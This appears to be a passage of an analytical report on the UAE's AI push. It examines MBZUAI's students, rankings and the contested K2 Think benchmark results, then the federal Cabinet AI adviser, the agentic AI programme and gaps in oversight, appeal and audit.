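The Emirati share has hardly moved, but the number of Emiratis has more than tripled in two and a half years. The undergraduate degree probably explains much of the recent growth. Emiratis made up over a quarter of its first class, and they were the largest national group among all new students in 2026. (The staff figure for November 2025 looks too high. A release from MBZUAI (2026) the following February gives 116, which fits better with the later total, since 24 people joined between January and August.)

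Graduate numbers are a better test of national capability than enrolment, and they are still small. The university had 318 alumni in February 2026. AcademicJobs' *Anticipation Builds for MBZUAI's Landmark 2026 Commencement* puts the class of 2026 at 144 and the Emirati share of the previous class at 20 per cent, but it is a page on a recruitment site and not a strong source. If about a fifth of all graduates have been Emirati, fewer than 100 citizens hold an MBZUAI degree. The national strategy aimed to train about 2,000 students a year in AI, though across all universities and to a much lower level.

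### How many graduates stay

In a factsheet of April 2024, MBZUAI put the share of its 111 graduates who had remained in the UAE's "AI ecosystem" at 90 per cent in one place and 86 per cent in another. The same page lists 69 graduates in industry and 28 in further study, a total of 97, or 87 per cent, so nearly three in ten of those who "stayed" were still students. By March 2025 there were 213 graduates, and MBZUAI put the share retained within a year of graduation at 78 per cent.

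Even the lower figure is high for a university whose students mostly come from abroad, and it is the best evidence that MBZUAI adds to the country's supply of AI specialists. But the figure has fallen, if the university measured it the same way both times. A year is also a short time, so a foreign engineer who works in Abu Dhabi for 18 months and then moves to London counts as retained. The February 2026 release breaks alumni down by field, with 44 per cent in research careers and 29 per cent in data and technology, but it does not give the share still in the country. The university also does not publish separate figures for Emiratis, who are the most likely to stay for good.

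The university also trains people who already have jobs. More than 10,000 professionals had completed its short courses by November 2025, and 203 senior officials and executives had finished a 16-week programme by March 2025, most of whom held federal government posts when they applied. Such courses can make officials better buyers of AI but won't make them engineers. The fee-paying applied master's degree, which started in 2025, goes further. Its first students include employees of the state oil company Adnoc and the satellite company Space42, according to The National's *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* (2026). This training comes closer to producing the broad base of engineers that Jeffrey Ding considers decisive.

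### What tenth place in the world measures

To show its quality, MBZUAI prefers to cite its position in CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their published research. The latest rank it has announced is tenth in the world in its chosen fields, as of February 2026.

CSRankings' *FAQ* sets out the method. The site counts papers at a short list of leading conferences. It splits the credit for each paper equally among all the authors, so a professor who writes a paper with four other people earns a fifth of a point. Only full-time academics who can supervise computer science doctorates by themselves earn points for their university. The site then adds up the points in each field and combines the fields with a geometric mean:

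average = ((a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (aₙ + 1))^(1/n)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the points in each of the n selected fields. The formula rewards breadth. A department with 8 points in each of two fields scores 9, while one with 16 points in one field and none in the other scores about 4.

Users choose which fields the ranking counts, and this choice greatly affects the rank of a specialised university. In September 2022 MBZUAI (2022) reported that it was 127th in computer science as a whole but 24th in the AI fields it worked in. In its selected fields, it rose to 18th by April 2024 and tenth by March 2025. The university added robotics and then computational biology to its selection during this period, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the selection alone.

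The method is public, does not depend on reputation surveys, and counts conference papers that expert reviewers have accepted. But it ignores how often other researchers cite a paper, and it measures a department's total output, not its output per person. It also credits academics' earlier papers to wherever they work now, so a university with enough money can rise quickly by hiring people who have already published a lot. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) that academics are rational and will work towards whatever a ranking counts. Tenth place is good evidence that Abu Dhabi has assembled a strong group of researchers, but little evidence of whether the UAE trained them or could replace them.

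### K2 Think

The university builds large AI models at its Institute of Foundation Models, which opened in 2023 and has laboratories in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its best-known early project was Jais, an Arabic language model made with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras. Jais filled a gap, because most large models were trained mainly on English text.

The university and G42 launched K2 Think on 9 September 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. MBZUAI (2025) claimed in its launch release that K2 Think beat leading reasoning models 20 times larger.

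Cheng, Fan and colleagues built K2 Think from Qwen2.5, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to use (*K2-Think*, 2025). They trained it on worked solutions, then on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers, rewarding it for correct ones. When a user asks a question, a second model writes a short plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and another model picks the best. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the system averaged 68.0 per cent, compared with 67.2 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and 64.4 for China's DeepSeek V3.1.

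Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich who run an independent mathematics benchmark published a rebuttal. They found that roughly half the questions in the largest test set, Omni-MATH-Hard, were also in K2 Think's training data, so the model might have reproduced answers instead of solving the problems. They objected that K2 Think had three attempts and help from an outside model, while its rivals had one unaided attempt. They also argued that the university had tested some rivals in outdated versions or at weaker settings. In their own tests, K2 Think performed decently for its size but far below the best models.

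The university's own figures support part of this. Of the 263 questions, 173 came from Omni-MATH-Hard, so the test with the leaked questions made up about two thirds of the headline average. The table shows the averages recalculated from the scores that Cheng and colleagues reported.

| System | Average over all questions (the paper's method) | Average with each test counted equally |
|---|---|---|
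| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| K2 Think without the plan or the extra attempts | 63.6 | 71.8 |

When each test counts equally, K2 Think scores lower than both of the larger models it was supposed to have beaten. Without the plan and the extra attempts, it also scores lower than Nvidia's model of the same size. The paper also contradicts itself on coding. The text describes K2 Think as easily beating the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, but the results table shows GPT-OSS 20B ahead by 73.2 to 64.0.

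The university does not seem to have answered the ETH researchers point by point. Its defenders can fairly say that the paper disclosed the plan and the three attempts, and that the critics found the leaked questions because the training data was public. Many companies publish neither such details nor their training data. The university's nearest thing to a reply is the next version of the model, K2 Think V2, released in January 2026. It is built on K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that the university's own institute trained from scratch and released with its data and code in December 2025, as described in MBZUAI's *K2* (2025). According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the team removed test questions from the new training data and had an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, evaluate the result. Those steps meet two of the main criticisms for the new model, but they do not make the September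 scores more reliable.

The claims for V2 are also more modest. The university calls it the strongest "fully open-source" reasoning model, a category that excludes DeepSeek and Qwen because their makers do not release their training data. When V2 did not have the right answer on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it made one up 52 per cent of the time. That rate is still poor, but much lower than the previous 89 per cent.

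The university also calls V2 "fully sovereign", and the model no longer depends on a Chinese base model. But according to MBZUAI (2026), some of its science questions came from an Nvidia dataset, and Cerebras was a launch partner. The more useful achievement is that a team at the university can now train a large model from scratch and publish every step, which very few universities can do. It is not publicly known how much of that skill is in Abu Dhabi and how much is in the California and Paris laboratories.

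### Foreign staff, academic freedom and the war

Most of the people who produce this research are foreigners, and they could leave. The university reports how many of its academics came from top institutions abroad but not how many are Emirati. The usual reply, a reasonable one, is that a country without an academic tradition has to import its first generation of professors, who will train the second. Other countries have done this, but the UAE's second generation has barely started. The university chose the first holder of its Ruwwad fellowship for Emirati researchers only in 2026, and he went to Oxford (Christou, 2026, *MBZUAI fellowship puts Emiratis at forefront of AI research*). More than 40 of the doctoral students who started in August 2026 had taken their master's degree at MBZUAI, which is a better sign, but the university did not say how many were Emirati.

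Academic freedom is a harder objection to answer. The 2019 law does not mention it, and the UAE imprisoned the doctoral student Matthew Hedges over research on its security policy. Most of MBZUAI's work is technical, such as developing faster training methods, and is unlikely to get a researcher into trouble. The risk is greater for anyone who studies how the police use facial recognition, or whether a government system treats foreign workers fairly. AI researchers elsewhere routinely study these subjects, and the UAE will need people who understand them as its ministries hand more work to AI. There is no well-known case of the university punishing someone for a paper, but this does not rule out self-censorship, which leaves no record.

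The university has also had to choose between China and the United States. It began with two trustees based in Beijing and used an Alibaba model as late as September 2025. It now has an American chip executive on its board, a laboratory in California and its own base model. The change was prudent, because Washington had pressed G42 to cut its links with China. But it left the university more dependent on the United States than it had been on China, since the American government can refuse to license the next shipment of chips, while Alibaba cannot take back a model that anyone may download.

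The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, could have made all of this recruitment harder, but there is little sign of that so far. The August intake was about the same size as the year before, and the number of academics rose by 24. The number of new graduate students fell from 288 in 2025 to a little over 260 in 2026, but a larger undergraduate class made up for it. The university did not publish a new figure for applications, which would have shown any loss of interest sooner than enrolment does. Academics tend to accept posts months before they move, so many of those who arrived in 2026 had probably decided before the war, and the 2027 intake will be a better test.

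## AI inside government: what it does and who answers for it

AI systems now advise the UAE Cabinet, summarise papers for Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, and help a few federal offices with procurement and tax audits. Officials have published much more about their plans for these systems than about how well the systems work.

### The Cabinet's AI adviser

On 20 June 2025 Mohammed bin Rashid announced on X that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions as these bodies made them and give technical advice, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

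On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Officials have not explained whether this is the National AI System promised in 2025. Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes the adviser as new and does not mention the earlier system. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reported in the spring that the National AI System had been in place on all federal boards since January, but it gave no example of the system being used and may only have repeated the plan. The adviser is probably the part of the 2025 promise that applied to the Cabinet, about eight months late. If an AI system had been advising ministers since January, officials would have had good reason to mention it in September.

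The adviser consists of 32 specialised AI assistants. They examine the policies, laws and programmes that go before the Cabinet and its ministerial council, and estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects. They also compare proposals with practice abroad and with national priorities, make recommendations, and follow up on decisions. They work from an "approved set of inputs and sources", which the government has not listed. The choice of sources matters because a system given only ministries' own figures will tend to reach the ministries' conclusions. Officials also haven't said who built the adviser or which AI models it uses.

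The adviser's published job is to recommend, and no official has said that it has a vote. At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions, supported by agentic AI and the adviser, to keep government running and speed up decisions. The Arabic version, Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), places this within a "governance framework" but does not give the framework's rules. Many cabinets approve routine matters between meetings by circulating papers, and the new system may only make that quicker. It would be a much bigger change if ministers began to approve decisions after reading only the AI's summary.

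The public has almost no evidence of how ministers use the adviser. The government has not released any of the adviser's recommendations, a count of the proposals the adviser has examined or an example of ministers rejecting its advice. Such examples may never appear, because confidentiality is one of the system's stated principles and cabinets generally keep their papers private. A yearly count of recommendations accepted and rejected would show whether ministers challenge the adviser, without revealing confidential material.

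### From announcement to programme

The agentic AI programme affects far more people, but the criteria for assessing ministers on it don't cover mistakes. Mohammed bin Rashid announced the programme on 23 April 2026, under the President's directives, and said he would assess ministers on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools, according to the Dubai Media Office.

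Five days later he renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Sheikh Mansour as chairman. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and draft laws before they reach the Cabinet and supervises AI projects across the federal government. Mansour therefore oversees the task force that runs the programme and chairs the council that reviews its progress.

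On 18 May the Cabinet approved the first list of services to convert. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* names four categories of service (for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public) but not the individual services. The Cabinet also told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head.

Two days later Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the task force, presented five tracks of work, each with a named leader, to more than 400 officials. AI minister Omar Al Olama leads on technology and data. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, leads on internal operations such as finance and human resources. Al Gergawi said his own ministry already ran about 140 AI assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026).

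The first working agents also appeared in May. Middle East AI News counts four, and The Week (2026) reports that the areas they cover include procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. In June, 50 federal bodies started 90-day projects to build their own agents. Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reports that by September the government had finished surveying its services, operations and tasks, and ministries had proposed projects for the next phase.

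On 25 November the Cabinet approved an agentic AI strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Ministries will be able to reuse each other's work, which should save money. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, an AI assistant that people will use from March 2027 to request government services on their phones. Mohammed bin Rashid ordered every federal body to connect its services to Mira on Cabinet-approved timetables, according to Al Bayan.

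Two days later the government named 17 partners for FedAI. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists the strategy's main targets:

- train 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cut the time needed to complete government operations and develop strategies by at least 50 per cent
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent
- run at least 90 per cent of agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure

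The training target is the easiest to check. Nine technology companies will help with the training, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026), and the government will consider training in promotions. Al Gergawi expects the 80,000 to do the work of 800,000. He says AI frees people for other work rather than replacing them. But if he is even half right about productivity, the government will need far fewer office staff for its present work, and many Emiratis want those jobs.

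The accuracy target makes little sense as written. Accuracy can rise by 90 per cent only if it starts below about 53 per cent, and ministries presumably already get more than half their work right. In May Al Gergawi had promised a 100 per cent improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions, which has the same problem. Officials may mean they will cut errors by 90 per cent, which would be sensible and very ambitious, but nobody outside government could check it without knowing today's error rate.

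### Half of what?

The 50 per cent target is also hard to check because officials have described it in several ways. Webindia123's news agency report *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) gives the August version.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the wording | What the 50 per cent covers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Mohammed bin Rashid | Sectors and services |
| 18 May | The Cabinet | Services and operations ("at least" 50 per cent) |
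| 20 May | Al Gergawi | Internal operations and services, as two separate targets |
| 10 August | News agency report | Operations, services and tasks |
| 27 November | Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Crown Prince of Dubai | Sectors, services and processes |

Services are the easiest of these to count. In September the Cabinet reported that federal bodies had handled more than 308 million transactions through 1,633 digital services in 2025. Half of those services would be about 817, but some are much busier than others. If the 817 least used services handled 5 per cent of all transactions, converting them would meet the target by number of services but leave 95 per cent of transactions unchanged. Converting a few dozen of the busiest services might change most people's dealings with the state but would fall far short of 817.

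The figure of 1,633 also leaves out internal operations such as payroll and procurement. The government surveyed these in the programme's first phase, so it must have some idea of how many there are, but it has not published a total.

It is also unclear what counts as converted. An agent might have to handle a request from start to finish, or it might be enough that people can request the service through Mira while staff process it as before. Sky News Arabia's *"ميره" وFedAI* (2026) reports that the Cabinet has made Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If a connection to Mira is enough, the government could pass 50 per cent without changing how any official decides a case.

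The ministries' own teams set targets and choose the indicators, and the Prime Minister judges their ministers on the results. Ministers therefore have a strong reason to choose generous definitions. Mansour's council can question them, but it also wants the programme to succeed. The government will therefore probably be able to announce that it has met the target by April 2028, when the two years end. The announcement would mean much more if the government first published the full list of services and operations, defined what an agent must do for each to count, and had an auditor from outside the programme check the result. It should also report the share of transactions that agents handle, which is closer to what the public would notice.

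### Abu Dhabi's own programme

Abu Dhabi started earlier and set a more ambitious target. In January 2025 its government launched a digital strategy for 2025–2027 with a budget of AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion). The government aims to become the world's first to run fully on AI by 2027. The plan includes automating all government processes and introducing more than 200 AI tools. An expert quoted by The National (2026) said agents were already running simulations and predictions in "critical systems across Abu Dhabi", but gave no results.

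On 17 September 2026, Al Bayan reported that the Executive Council had used an AI platform in a meeting for the first time. Before a meeting, the platform analyses the proposals and summarises each agenda item. During the meeting, it suggests questions, helps members check facts and proposes recommendations. Afterwards, it writes the minutes and tracks what departments have to do. At that meeting, Sheikh Khaled approved the expansion of a nursery programme from 3,000 places to 12,000 by 2029. It is not known whether the AI influenced the decision.

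The designers of this platform say that council members can trace each output and decision back to the original documents. On paper, that makes it easier to hold to account than the federal adviser, because a member who doubts a summary can check it, although the public cannot.

### Faster laws

In April 2025, the Cabinet approved the use of AI in lawmaking. The plan is to link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, so that software can suggest where a law needs to change. Officials said this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent.

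That figure is a forecast. Al Hammadi said in January 2026 that the government was still developing the system (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026), so nobody could yet have measured the saving. She also said that the UAE had updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation, but she presented this as groundwork for the AI system, not a result of it.

AI could plausibly save some time, because today's models can compare a draft with thousands of pages of existing law in minutes. But besides drafting laws, ministries also consult, negotiate and work out what a rule will cost the people who have to follow it. Because the assembly is only advisory, the officials who review a draft are the main safeguard against a bad one. If AI saves time on drafting, the government could use some of it for longer public consultation.

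### Who has the authority?

Mohammed bin Rashid promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" when he announced the agentic AI target. Al Hammadi now leads the track that will move half of internal operations to AI. Three months before the announcement, she said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human".

The two statements are compatible. A minister could let an agent renew simple licences and still be responsible for every renewal, just as he is for the work of junior staff. The Week describes roughly this arrangement, in which agents carry out the work and officials keep judgment over "consequential matters". August's workshop on using AI in policymaking adopted the motto "human leads, AI enables".

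Officials have not published a list of the decisions that agents may not take. The UAE government's public guidance, *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), describes AI systems that "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks", but does not specify where their authority ends. Tax auditing shows why such a list is needed. An agent could check the arithmetic in a return, choose which companies to audit, or decide that a company owes more tax. The first is clerical, but the other two could cost a business a lot of money.

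Human approval can also become a formality. An official who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day, and whose promotion depends partly on AI training, has little reason to stop and disagree with one. Ministries could measure this by recording how often staff overrule an agent and how long they spend on each case.

### Error and appeal

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the federal plan "reckless" in an essay reprinted by Taipei Times (2026). They argue that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one. Agents also act in long chains of steps, which makes it hard to find out what went wrong. Citizens end up having to prove the system wrong, they say, when the state should have to justify its decision.

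Their examples are serious, but neither is a case of agentic AI. Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for debts that were supposedly unlawful. Robodebt mostly relied on a crude calculation that spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, and officials in both countries continued despite complaints. A modern AI system might have avoided the calculation error, but it would not have helped the people whose complaints officials ignored, so the comparison with agentic AI is strongest on the handling of appeals.

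Appeals are also where the UAE differs most from the countries in the essay. Dutch journalists and members of parliament exposed the benefits scandal, and the government resigned. An Australian royal commission investigated Robodebt. American courts stopped the algorithms that had cut home care for disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho. The UAE has courts too, but it has no opposition parties and little independent press, so a similar error could last longer there. Foreign residents need a permit to stay, and someone who fears losing it may not want to complain.

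The essay appeared within days of the April announcement, before the Cabinet had assigned responsibility to each ministry. Since then the government has told ministries to protect privacy and provide human support "when needed". These instructions address part of the criticism but leave open who decides when a person needs a human. Participants at a roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East wanted stronger protections: access to a human decision-maker, a way to appeal, and the ability to reverse decisions that affect people's rights.

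Aben Pagar of the consultancy Konexo told Computer Weekly that Gulf governments' rules on AI are often stronger on paper than in practice (*UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*). He wants every AI system to have a named owner responsible for its performance and risks. The UAE has partly done this by putting ministers in charge of their own teams, but a minister with dozens of agents cannot know each one well. *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* (Alzaabi, 2026), an article in an Abu Dhabi daily, also reports calls for human oversight and reliable data.

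The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) lists the plan as an "AI hazard" because of the harm it might cause. The listing adds little to the critics' case, since the entry was at least partly written by AI and records no actual harm.

### Foreign suppliers

The government calls FedAI "sovereign", but several of its suppliers are American. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, along with the Emirati company Arabic.AI. Abu Dhabi has its own agreements with OpenAI.

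The government's response is a target of running 90 per cent of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. That would make it harder for outsiders to reach the data, but it would not give the UAE control over the models. A foreign company could still raise its prices, withdraw a model or stop updating it, and the US government could restrict what US companies sell. Having 17 partners makes the government less dependent on any one company, but no less dependent on the United States. For its most important services, the government could reduce that dependence by keeping a tested replacement, such as an open model that it can run itself.

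There are also physical risks. Computer Weekly has reported outages at Amazon's cloud service in the UAE during the war on Iran. If Mira becomes the only way to reach federal services, one failure could cut people off from all of them, so the government would be wise to keep a telephone line and some staffed counters.

### The rules on appeal and audit

Some existing rights should still apply when an agent is involved. A company that disputes a tax decision can ask the Federal Tax Authority to reconsider it, then go to a disputes committee and finally to court. The decision is legally the authority's, whatever software it used. But people will find it hard to challenge an agent's reasoning if they don't know that an agent was involved or what data it relied on, and the government has not published a general requirement to tell them either of these things.

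The 2021 personal data law gives people a right to object to automated decisions that seriously affect them. But the law exempts government bodies, so the right doesn't cover the decisions that ministries are about to automate. Extending the right to those decisions would be the simplest way to create a general right of appeal.

Errors in official records could also spread further. In April the Cabinet made digital records the official source of core data and told government bodies to collect information once and share it. This saves people from filling in the same form repeatedly, but a wrong date or salary in one record could now affect every agent that uses it. The Cabinet promised continuous checks on data quality but did not announce a procedure for residents to correct a record.

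The rules on audit are even less detailed. The new federal AI authority has a compliance role, but its chairman, Al Olama, also leads the programme's technology track and would be checking systems he helped introduce. The UAE Accountability Authority, the federal auditor, is better placed to check them. The government has not published any rule requiring it to audit AI agents, or requiring ministries to record what their agents do and report serious mistakes.

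Health care may get binding rules first. In May the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in medicine that will cover legal liability, safety standards and patients' rights. The Cabinet has not announced a similar law for tax, residency permits or welfare payments.
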